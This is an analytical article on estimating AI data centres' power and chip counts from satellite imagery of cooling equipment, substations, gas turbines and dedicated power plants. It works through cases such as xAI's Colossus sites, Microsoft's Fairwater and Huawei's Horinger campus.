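Cars were also parked in front of Building 4, but they are weak evidence because they show only that people are probably on site. Building 2 looked complete in June 2026 but had no signs of operation. A local government notice recorded a completion filing in September, so Epoch AI added three months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open in late December.

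Turning fans suggest that the cooling system is on, but they don't show how many chips are inside. During commissioning, engineers often run electric heaters in place of servers to test the cooling, and wind can turn an idle fan. Fans that appear to be turning in several images taken months apart would therefore be much better evidence of operation than a single image.

### What thermal satellites have shown

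Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to check whether a data center is operating. But a drone has to fly near the site, so outsiders studying China need satellites.

Public thermal satellites are too coarse for most of this work. Sentinel-3C, the subject of ESA's *First thermal images from Sentinel-3C radiometer*, has thermal pixels about a kilometre wide. The main building of Colossus 1 would fill about 7% of one pixel. It would cover about seven of Landsat's 100-metre pixels, enough to notice a warm roof but not to tell which cooling units were on. It would cover about 5,700 pixels at the 3.5-metre resolution of SatVu's HotSat-2.

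SatVu's main data-center example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, released in January 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports the company's explanation that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat patterns that indicate which parts of the campus are running. This is plausible, and the image shows that a satellite can pick out equipment of that size. But SatVu published no operating records or meter readings to confirm which parts were running.

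The Rockdale image must also have been about two years old when SatVu presented it as an example of near-real-time monitoring. According to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, the company's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, and HotSat-2 didn't launch until March 2026.

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu promises to detect when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and to check whether the site's heat matches the operator's stated capacity. It gives no example of either. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although cloud blocks thermal infrared.

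The best demonstration so far is at an oil refinery. HotSat-2 imaged the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, and SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the heat revealed activity two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The announcement is independent evidence that the refinery was running. But none of the three sites in the release is a data center, and refineries contain furnaces and flares, which are much hotter than anything on the outside of a data center. The release also puts an Australian gas plant at "50% operational capacity" without explaining how SatVu arrived at the figure.

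Measuring a site's load is harder than telling whether it is running, because the temperature of a surface may barely change when the load does. Suppose a site removes 100 MW of heat with air that leaves 10 °C warmer than it entered. If the load falls to 50 MW and the fans slow to half the airflow, the air still leaves 10 °C warmer, and a satellite would record much the same temperature around the fans. If the operator switched off half the cooling units instead, a sharp thermal image could show it. Transformers get hotter as they carry more power, but they also give off some heat when they are connected and carrying almost no power. Sun, wind and air temperature affect all these surfaces.

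SatVu has shown that heat can reveal activity at an industrial site, but not that it can measure a data center's load. More images are coming, since HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June 2026 and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) announced the first pictures from another satellite that December. These images still need to be compared with metered consumption. Texas bitcoin mines would suit this test because many of them shut down when electricity is expensive, so a satellite could photograph the same equipment at high and low load.

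## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts use the size of a data center's cooling system to estimate how much power the data center could use, because nobody has shown that a thermal image can measure how much it is using. An operator has to install enough cooling for every chip to run at full power on a hot day, and has little reason to install far more. Excluding the computers, cooling is the second-largest cost after the electrical system, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm.

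Most other visible clues to a data center's power are less reliable than its cooling equipment. Floor area is a poor guide because Meta's H-shaped data centers are much bigger than competitors' buildings of similar power. Operators often buy enough backup generators to cover a site's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than that. A chip count would be more reliable than anything visible from outside, but companies rarely publish one.

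Cooling estimates can also be used to check a company's claims about power capacity. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced the site had reached a gigawatt when Epoch AI's satellite analysis showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Even if the site had twice the estimated cooling, it couldn't have run at a gigawatt for long, however many chips it held.

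### How the model works

Epoch AI's estimate takes four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the ground area of a unit.
4. Read the unit's probable capacity from a regression.

The regression is a line or curve fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. For air-cooled chillers, it predicts capacity from the number of fans. Epoch AI uses a separate model for cooling towers.

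Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling fans because a fan can move only so much air, and each kilogram of air can carry away only so much heat. At a given air speed, the airflow depends on the fan's area. A 5.5-metre fan is about 18 pixels wide in an image with 30 cm pixels, so an error of one pixel in measuring the diameter changes the calculated area by about 11%.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give typical capacities for large cooling units, including dry coolers. A dry cooler's fans blow air over a closed coil of hot water, without refrigeration or evaporation.

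| Equipment | Fans on a large unit | Heat it can remove | Units needed for 100 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaporative cooling tower (one cell) | 1 large fan | 7–8 MW | 13–15 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 18 small fans | 2 MW | 50 |
| Dry cooler | More than 20 small fans | 2 MW | 50 |

Two formulas then convert the cooling capacity into power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
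- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system has to remove along with the heat from the computers. It is smaller than the peak PUE because some of the site's electricity never heats the inside of the building. For example, an 18-fan chiller that removes 2 MW of heat uses about 500 kW of electricity, which it releases as heat outdoors.

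Suppose an analyst counts 100 of these chillers, which together can remove 200 MW of heat. Dividing by an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 182 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a total facility power of about 255 MW. The chillers themselves draw 50 MW, which is most of the difference between IT power and facility power.

### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI checked its tower model against a permit for Google's Omaha site. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

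The permit states the towers' capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers convert such flows into heat using the cooling-tower ton, a unit equal to 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) an hour, or 4,396 watts. By convention, each ton needs three gallons a minute:

- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 15,000 = 722.4 million BTU an hour
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by only 0.6%. But the permit gives a water flow, not heat, and the conversion assumes the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower. If Google's water cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would carry away about 44% more heat. The close match shows that Epoch AI can reproduce a tower's nominal rating from the size of its fans.

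It is much weaker evidence that the rating can be used to estimate IT power. With an overhead of 1.1, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply about 190 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's current entry for Omaha lists only 79 MW per building and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have sized the towers for extreme weather, included spares, or left room for chips that use more power.

Data from another Google campus suggest that the lower figure is closer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe three buildings there with 28 tower cells serving about 200 MW of IT load, or about 7 MW per cell. At that rate, Omaha's 14 cells would serve about 100 MW. Putting the nominal rating straight into the formula would probably overestimate the building's IT power by about a factor of two.

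### The wrong type of fan at Fairwater

Epoch AI's largest published mistake came from misidentifying the equipment, the first step. It applied its model for evaporative towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled.

Closed-loop coolers are easy to mistake for cooling towers because their fans can be as large. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a closed loop that carries hot water to cooling "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, cool it. More than 90% of the site's capacity uses this system, which loses no water to evaporation.

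A fan can remove much more heat if the air it moves also evaporates water. A kilogram of air that warms from 25 to 35 °C carries away about 10 kilojoules. If the same air passes over wet surfaces and leaves saturated at 30 °C, it carries away around 40 kilojoules on a moderately humid day. Mistaking a dry system for a wet one can therefore inflate a power estimate about fourfold.

That is roughly what happened. Epoch AI now estimates the IT power of Fairwater's first building at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* reports a similar capacity of 337.6 MW. The correction wasn't immediate or simple. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* gave about a gigawatt per building but warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates.

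SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) lists only 114 MW for the first two halls combined. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft says the data center connects hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, in racks of 72. Lockwood's technical notes on Fairwater rate each rack at 140 kW, so 114 MW would supply fewer than 60,000 chips, while 369 MW would supply about 190,000.

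Confusing a dry cooler with an air-cooled chiller would cause a much smaller error, because each removes about 2 MW of heat with around 20 small fans. If the fans are large, an analyst needs to know whether the system evaporates water. White vapour in a winter image would show that it does, but without such an image, an outsider studying a Chinese site may have no permit or company description to check.

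Counting towers without measuring them can also mislead. Permits for Google's Cedar Rapids data center indicate more than twice as many towers per building as at Omaha, but Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* forecasts about the same power per building. The towers at Cedar Rapids may be smaller.

### Why the same equipment can have different capacities

Even if an analyst identifies and measures a cooling unit correctly, its real capacity may be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Manufacturers' specifications show this range because capacity depends on the conditions in which the equipment runs. A chiller estimated at 2 MW could therefore have a real capacity of 1 to 4 MW. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

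One of those conditions is fan speed, as TechSpot notes in its account of the method. Slowing a fan by 10% reduces its airflow by about 10% but its electricity use by 27%. At half speed, it moves half as much air using an eighth of the power. An operator with enough space can therefore save electricity by installing extra fans and running them all slowly. An analyst who assumes they run at normal speed will overestimate the site's power.

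A chiller's capacity also depends on temperature. The 18-fan chiller is rated at 2 MW when the outside air is 35 °C and the water enters at 30 °C and leaves at 20 °C. Colder water or hotter air would make the compressor work harder and reduce the capacity. An analyst can look up the local climate but can't see the water temperature.

These errors don't cancel out across a large site. If an operator installs a hundred identical chillers and runs them all the same way, the model's estimates will all be off in the same direction. Counting more units makes the count more accurate, but it doesn't improve the estimate of capacity per unit.

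### Spare and unused cooling

Operators install spare equipment so that a failure or repair doesn't force them to shut down computers. If a building needs ten chillers and has eleven, counting all of them makes the power estimate 10% too high. If it needs five and has seven, the estimate is 40% too high.

Images rarely show which units are spares. In January 2026, vapour was rising from five of the seven towers at each of two Google buildings in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* inferred from this that the buildings were running close to full capacity. The other two towers at each building could have been spares, but cold air also lets each tower remove more heat, so Google may have needed only five in January but all seven in July.

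Extra cooling sometimes serves other customers or future expansion. In notes republished by Globaia (2026), Epoch AI counts 53 rooftop chillers with 20 fans each at a Melbourne data center. At 2 MW for every 18 fans, they could remove about 118 MW of heat. The cloud company Firmus has announced only 18,400 chips there, which need about 41 MW. Epoch AI considers the cooling more than enough for the chips and uses the smaller figure, based on the announcement. Epoch AI also doesn't attribute the cooling at an Atlanta building to xAI alone, because xAI rents only part of the space.

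At Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, cooling equipment and generators give different estimates of the third building's power. When Google expanded the first building, its dry coolers grew by 75% and its generators by 83%, so both suggested a similar increase in power. But the third building's array of dry coolers is more than twice the size of the first building's. Scaling up from the first building's 81 MW gives over 162 MW, while the generators listed in a permit application suggest about 139 MW. Epoch AI trusts the generator estimate more in this case.

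Operators can also upgrade the cooling on existing buildings, which an analyst looking only for new construction would miss. At Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, near Beijing, workers began installing new chillers on existing buildings in July 2024. Epoch AI now counts 169 MW of IT power across six of those buildings.

### Buildings without fans to count

Amazon's standard buildings need a different approach because they have no obvious fans outside. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found no outdoor cooling units at a campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 MW of IT power. They think Amazon draws outside air in through slatted openings in the walls, passes it through the computer rooms, and blows it out with exhaust fans on the roof. Microsoft and Meta have used similar designs.

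Air enters and leaves these buildings through vents and roof chimneys, which are harder to measure from above than a row of chillers. Epoch AI does not include these buildings in its cooling model.

Epoch AI relies instead on Amazon building the same design repeatedly. It attributes 398 MW of IT power to seven buildings at an Indiana campus and 284 MW to five at a Mississippi site, or about 57 MW per building at each.

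The Indiana figure has some independent support. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in the state. At 398 MW, that is about 800 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and the network. Applying the same figure in Mississippi is reasonable only if Amazon equips its buildings there the same way.

Even a thermal camera can miss cooling on the sides of a building. When SynMax flew a drone over Fairwater in August 2026, it saw warm coils in one hall's large cooling array but no strong heat signal from a longer hall with cooling units on its sides. The longer hall probably doesn't hold the AI chips, since Lockwood describes a long, air-cooled building beside the main one for storage and ordinary processors, which need less concentrated cooling.

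### Do newer designs hide the signal?

Older data centers often chill their cooling water to about 7 °C, which usually requires refrigeration. Nvidia's newest servers can use liquid at up to 45 °C. The liquid leaves the chips at about 55 °C, which is hotter than the outside air in most places, so fans can cool it without a chiller. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says that some climates might need chillers for about 1% of the year. Nvidia has an interest in making this sound easy because it sells the servers, but *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the main American association of cooling engineers, also says that warm water should shift cooling to dry coolers.

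Even without chillers, NVIDIA's design needs dry coolers, which NVIDIA describes as large radiator coils outside the building. These can be easier to spot than cooling towers because each unit removes less heat, so a site needs more of them. SemiAnalysis' *From Tokens to Burgers* counts around 130 dry coolers at Colossus 2 and another 135 that can also use evaporating water to cool the incoming air. Together they serve 400 MW of IT power, or about 1.5 MW per unit.

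Warm water makes it harder to calculate power from the number of cooling units. At fixed flows of air and water, the heat a dry cooler removes is proportional to the temperature difference between the incoming water and the incoming air. If a unit removes 1 MW with water at 45 °C and air at 35 °C, it removes 2 MW when the water is at 55 °C, and 2.5 MW if the air is also cooler, at 30 °C. The unit looks the same from above in all three cases, and a model based on cooler water would underestimate the power of a site with hot water.

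This matters in northern China, where some operators already do without central chillers. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis researchers visited Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, whose first phase has 120 MW of IT capacity. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campus's liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop with no central chiller plant, and that this design is common in the region and has run at scale in northern China for years.

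Omitting central chillers removes less satellite evidence than it might seem to, because the large chillers that work with cooling towers are indoors, where satellites can't see them. Satellites see the equipment that finally releases the heat, and Galaxy's water loop still has to release its heat somewhere. Some smaller chillers may also remain, since the design removes only the central plant.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Galaxy's first phase at 118 MW, very close to the figure that Tan and colleagues report. This agreement doesn't test the cooling model, because Epoch AI doesn't explain in that source how it arrived at the number, and both figures may come from the developer.

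Whatever their cooling design, data centers usually release their heat into the outside air. Liquid-cooled sites use cooling towers, dry coolers or air-cooled chillers, on the ground or on the roof, while sites with direct air cooling use large openings and exhaust fans. The main exceptions send the heat elsewhere. Google cools a data center in Finland with seawater, and the cloud company Nebius supplies heat from another Finnish site to nearby homes. Counting fans at sites like these could miss much of the capacity, so an analyst would have to rely on the electrical equipment.

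## Substations, turbines and dedicated power plants

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a site can already support, but operators often size power equipment for the computing they plan to add. Builders usually add cooling one hall at a time. A substation is harder to enlarge, and large transformers can take more than two years to arrive, so operators tend to order enough transformer capacity for several halls at once. A big substation beside bare ground therefore suggests that more buildings are coming.

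Power equipment serves the whole facility, including cooling, so an analyst has to divide its capacity by the peak PUE to get IT power. With 300 MW of grid supply and a peak PUE of 1.4, a site could run about 214 MW of computing equipment.

### Reading a substation

The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes substations from switchyards, which only route power between lines at the same voltage and generally have no visible transformers. An analyst who can count the transformers and estimate their rating can calculate how much power would remain if one failed:

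Firm capacity = (number of transformers − 1) × rating × power factor

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The power factor, usually about 0.95 at a data center, is the share of this rating that does useful work. Three 100 MVA transformers, one of them a spare, therefore have a firm capacity of 190 MW. Counting the spare would give 285 MW.

A transformer's power rating is hard to estimate from satellite imagery because a more powerful transformer isn't much bigger. The cross-section of its iron core limits the voltage, and the cross-section of its windings limits the current. Both cross-sections grow with the square of the transformer's length, so in an idealised design the rating grows with the fourth power. Doubling the rating makes the transformer only 19% longer, and overestimating its length by 10% inflates the estimated rating by 46%.

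The power lines set another limit:

Power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

At 1,000 amperes, a 161-kilovolt (kV) circuit carries about 265 MW, a 220 kV circuit about 360 MW and a 500 kV circuit about 820 MW. Higher voltages need longer insulators and taller pylons, so analysts can roughly estimate the voltage from sharp images and the pylons' shadows. This method is particularly useful in China, where roofs often hide the transformers, but it doesn't work for underground cables.

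On 29 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was getting a 500 kV connection for almost a gigawatt of additional power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that would supply it, had not confirmed a capacity, a date or a line. A gigawatt at 500 kV needs about 1,200 amperes, which one such line can easily carry. At 161 kV it would need about 3,800 amperes and several circuits. A new 500 kV line would therefore make the claim plausible by showing that the site could receive that much power, but it would not show how much TVA had agreed to deliver.

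### Three substations at Colossus 1

The simplest way to estimate a substation's capacity is to compare it with a similar one whose capacity is known. The Federation did this at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked an existing 8 MW substation to the northeast and a future 150 MW one to the northwest on a satellite image. An image from October 2025 shows another to the southeast, about the same size as the northwestern one. The Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which would bring the total to 308 MW.

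The utility, MLGW (2025), reported that May that the site was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and that another substation was under construction to supply a further 150 MW. The total of 300 MW is within 3% of the estimate. But MLGW published its figures five months before the satellite took the image, so the match isn't a blind test. The comparison was also easy because the same customer paid for both new substations within about a year.

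The old substation shows the risk of judging capacity by appearance. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* describes a plan to raise its capacity to 50 MW by adding several circuit breakers, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost* reports that the utility did so in the summer of 2024. The 8 MW in the May 2025 statement must therefore be what xAI was drawing from the substation, not the most it could supply. The upgrade increased capacity sixfold, but the added circuit breakers would be very easy to miss from above.

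MLGW's documents gave more warning than the images. The fact sheet disclosed the 150 MW request while the site was still relying on the old substation. TVA's board approved the request in November 2024, after xAI agreed to install batteries and cut its consumption within 30 minutes of being asked, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). By May 2025, xAI was receiving the full 150 MW.

MLGW expected to supply the next 150 MW by December 2025, but WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports that the TVA board authorised up to 150 MW more "firm" power for xAI in February 2026. This was probably for the southeastern substation, although WHVO doesn't name the site. The supplier commits to provide firm power at all times, so xAI may already have been drawing some power on weaker terms. Even so, an analyst who treated the finished substation as proof of a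 300 MW supply would have done so months before the formal approval.

### Counting gas turbines

xAI didn't wait for the grid. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) announced that photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the site. Their combined capacity was 422 MW, almost the same as that of a TVA gas plant in nearby Brownsville.

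From above, gas turbines stand in rows, all facing the same way. Their exhaust stacks look like circles and their air filters like grey squares. The turbines are larger than diesel generators.

Estimating a site's generating capacity requires identifying its turbines as well as counting them, because turbine models differ greatly in power. The site's 35 turbines averaged about 12 MW each. The turbines in its later permit are SMT-130s, trailer-mounted machines that produce about 16 MW each. If all 35 had been SMT-130s, their capacity would have been about 560 MW, a third more than the real total.

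Even the correct turbine capacity is a poor measure of consumption. In 2025 the head of MLGW told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that the first 150 MW of grid power ran about half of what was in the building and temporary turbines ran the rest. The turbines were therefore supplying around 150 MW, about a third of the 422 MW capacity of those photographed in April. Adding that full capacity to the 150 MW from the grid gives 572 MW, nearly twice what the site was using.

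Thermal images can show which turbines are running, but not at what load. The mayor of Memphis maintained that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, but thermal photographs from another flight showed heat coming from at least 33. Together with the utility's account, these photographs suggest that xAI was running many turbines at part load.

Fuel supply also limits how much power a site can generate. MLGW reports that xAI paid for an 8-inch connection to a 16-inch gas main. With gas at 40 bar moving at 20 metres a second, an 8-inch pipe can feed roughly 330 MW of turbines that are 35% efficient. At 20 bar it can feed half as much. Satellite images can show the trench while crews lay the pipe, but not the gas pressure.

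### What the permits add

The Federation's account of the turbines includes a 2024 permit for 15 temporary units, which appears to be wrong. The Southern Environmental Law Center wrote in April 2025 that xAI was operating without any permit, and the Tri-State Defender reports that the county issued a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. It was disputed whether the earlier turbines needed a permit. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation that appealed the county's decisions, objected that officials had wrongly exempted them as "nonroad engines", a category that normally covers equipment such as construction machinery.

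The county is the most reliable source. In April 2026, the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced a request to turn the construction permit into an operating permit and reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The October 2025 satellite image had shown 12 turbines six months earlier, but only the paperwork identified the turbine model. The applicant was CTC Property LLC, so someone searching the notices for "xAI" would not have found it.

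Neither source is enough evidence to add the turbines' capacity to the grid supply. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, called the permanent turbines an emergency backup. Twelve SMT-130s can produce almost 200 MW. If they only replace grid power during a cut, counting them would overstate the site's 300 MW supply by about two-thirds.

Batteries cause a similar problem. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image taken in July shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers. The batteries can cover a shortage or smooth sudden changes in the chips' demand, but they have to recharge, so they don't raise the average power available.

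At Colossus 2, anyone who checked only the local grid connection would have made the opposite and much worse mistake of concluding that almost nothing was happening. In July 2025, MLGW was supplying only about 0.5 MW to that address (MLGW, 2025). By September 2026, the site had an estimated 946 MW of IT power. xAI got its electricity from across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025) reports that the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant there, about a mile from the data center. Mississippi's regulators later permitted 41 gas turbines for MZX Tech, which NAACP (2026) identifies as an xAI affiliate.

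### Why backup generators now underestimate large sites

Backup generators used to be one of the best guides to a data center's peak power. An ordinary cloud company can't let its customers' services go down in a power cut, so it buys enough diesel generators to run the whole site. American air permits list the number of generators and the power of each. At Google's Storey County site, Epoch AI trusted the generators more than the cooling as a guide to peak power.

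Training can tolerate interruptions, which probably explains much of the shortfall in backup power that Epoch AI finds at the largest AI sites. A training run regularly saves its progress, so after a power cut the developer can restart from the last saved copy and lose only the work done since then. Backup power may therefore need to cover only the stored data, the network and some of the cooling. On-site gas turbines and batteries can also provide some of the backup that diesel generators used to provide.

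A permit that lists 40 diesel generators of 3 MW each implies a peak power of 120 MW if they cover the whole site, but 360 MW if they cover only a third of its load. At a very large AI site, it therefore makes more sense to treat generator capacity as a rough minimum and estimate the rest from the substation and cooling.

### Do power plants give an earlier warning?

A power plant can take much longer to build than a data hall, so in principle it could reveal a project years in advance. The table compares rough construction times for power plants with 18 months for a data hall, assuming both open on the same day.

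| Power source | Construction time | Head start over the data hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trailer-mounted gas turbines | Weeks to months | None |
| Solar farm | 6–12 months | None |
| Onshore wind farm | 1–2 years | Up to 6 months |
| Coal plant in China | 2–3 years | 6–18 months |
| Large gas plant | 2–3 years, after a wait for turbines | 6–18 months |
| Long-distance transmission line in China | 2–3 years | 6–18 months |
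| Nuclear reactor in China | 5–6 years | 3.5–4.5 years |

American projects can take far longer. Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, took ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. Developers proposed the SunZia transmission line in 2006 and began building it in 2023. Most of that delay was planning and permitting, which produce documents but no construction visible in satellite images.

AI companies are in a hurry, so they tend to choose the power sources that are quickest to install, which also give observers the least warning. Colossus 1, for example, used trailer-mounted turbines. A reactor would give years of warning, but few developers can predict that far ahead where they will want their chips.

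It is also hard to tell which customers a new plant was built to supply. Once a plant feeds the public grid, its electricity mixes with that from every other plant. A data center can sign a contract with a wind farm hundreds of kilometres away without receiving any particular share of its output. China adds several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so a new one-gigawatt coal plant is very weak evidence of an AI data center, even one in the same province.

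Documents can link a power plant to a data center. The Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a planned power project in Kentucky as specifically designed for a new data center at a former uranium-enrichment site. It names NextEra Energy Resources as the power developer and Brookfield as the company that would build and operate the data center. Common ownership is also useful evidence, as with MZX Tech and xAI. Without documents, the best physical evidence is a private power line that runs from the plant to the data center and serves nobody else.

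### Direct power supply in China

Such lines are becoming more common in China. In May 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and the National Energy Administration issued rules for "direct green power connection", in which a wind or solar plant supplies one user through a dedicated line. The user can still buy from the public grid when there isn't enough wind or sun. Projects that keep a grid connection must use at least 60% of the plant's available output themselves, and this power must cover at least 30% of the user's annual consumption.

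If the plant's average output is G, these percentages imply that the user's average demand is between 0.6 × G and G ÷ 0.3 (about 3.3 × G). The upper limit is more than five times the lower one, so the range is more useful as a sanity check than as an estimate.

The schemes vary widely in size. In October 2025, builders in Shanghai completed an underwater data center designed for 24 MW and supplied mainly by offshore wind. The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab is planned for 800 MW of IT power. Tan and colleagues report that its owner, the wind-turbine maker Envision, builds its own wind farms, a dedicated power line and the batteries that smooth the load. Ownership and the power line tie the wind farms to the campus, but they don't show who will use the chips. Envision is building the campus for two unnamed internet companies.

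Near Hohhot, the state-owned company Huadian has built a combined wind, solar and storage station to supply the Horinger data center cluster, according to Xinhua's *N China's Hohhot drives green computing power with data center construction* (2026). A promotional release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Hohhot, Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a 41 km dedicated line that carries wind power to data centers there without passing through the public grid. Satellite images of a one-kilometre-wide strip along the whole line would cost about $600 at the lowest commercial prices, although minimum orders could raise the bill.

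Once analysts have found a dedicated plant, they still can't read the data center's demand from its size. Wind and solar plants produce much less than their rated capacity on average, and planners often build more than the data centers need. Zhongwei, a computing hub in the northwestern region of Ningxia, is a good example. As 闫 (2026), in *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom*, reports, a 500 MW solar farm began supplying a China Mobile data center directly in May 2026, and a 1.5 GW wind farm was due to join it in September. Together they are meant to cover the cluster's demand of 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

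2,290,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 261 MW

The plants' rated capacity is almost eight times this average. If the solar farm averages 17% of its capacity and the wind farm 25%, they will produce about 460 MW, well above the demand. Applying the 2025 rules to that output would give a demand between 276 and 1,530 MW, and even the bottom of that range is slightly too high. Zhongwei supplies a whole cluster, and different rules may apply to it.

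The two gigawatts of new dedicated power plants at Zhongwei are evidence of a group of data center customers, but they don't show that any one of them has a frontier cluster, even though that much capacity could easily look like preparation for a gigawatt training site. The Zhongwei cluster already has ten large data center parks, and Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance all have data operations in the city. The 261 MW also includes data centers that are still to come.

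An electricity bill, when available, is much more informative than a substation or wind farm because it reflects actual consumption. According to the Hohhot release, China Mobile's Intelligent Computing Center there had electricity costs of about 290 million yuan in 2025, and the local price was about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If the center paid that price, it used roughly 806 million kilowatt-hours that year, an average of 92 MW. This estimate depends on a rounded price in a promotional text.

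A dedicated plant may also have nothing to do with AI. In Chifeng, another part of Inner Mongolia, Envision built 2 GW of wind, solar and storage with no connection to the public grid. The system's main customer is an ammonia plant, and the only data center it powers is a small pilot, but from above it could look like the power supply for an enormous data center.

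## From megawatts to chips: Huawei's Horinger campus

After estimating a site's IT power, analysts still have to work out how much computing it supports, which depends on chips they can't see. This is harder in China than in the United States because Chinese data centers may contain Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export controls, or smuggled Nvidia chips. Computing per megawatt varies about sixfold among these chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger campus goes through the calculation from the fans on the roofs to the number of chips.

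### From power to a number of chips

Epoch AI uses this formula:

- Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's figure for one chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead, the factor of 1.14, accounts for equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined, taken from Nvidia's standard 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72.

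A chip that uses 900 W by itself therefore needs about 1,566 W of IT power, so 100 MW can supply about 64,000 of them. Epoch AI's building-by-building figures for Horinger imply almost the same power, about 1,560 W, per Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip in 2025.

An overhead from an Nvidia rack may not apply to a Huawei system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis notes that the design includes optical links, which use more power than the copper cables inside Nvidia's rack but make sense in a country with plenty of electricity. If the combined overhead were 2.0 instead of 1.74, the same IT power would supply 13% fewer chips.

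### Inferring the type of chip

Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the site's owner and opening date. It estimates how many chips of each type the main companies have acquired over time, and normally assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. For a Google site running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips.

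This works best when a company installs mostly one kind of chip at a time. The sales records are estimates, because most chip designers don't disclose how many of each model they sell, and Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty is often significant. The reasoning can also be circular. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so they can't be used to identify the chips in those buildings. Epoch AI avoids this by using only the parts of its ownership data that come from other sources.

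### Why a megawatt means less with Huawei chips

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a good comparison, because SpaceX disclosed both the chips and the power for that site in its stock-market filing. The first cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, which use about 210 MW including their servers. Multiplying by the factor of 1.14 gives about 2,180 W of IT power per processor, so 100 MW supplies 46,000 processors. At about 2.5 H100e each, they are equivalent to 115,000 H100e.

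The same 100 MW supplies 64,000 Ascend 910Cs. Based on Huawei's disclosures, each provides about 0.76 H100e, for a total of 49,000 H100e. The Huawei site would have 40% more chips than the Nvidia site but less than half the computing capacity.

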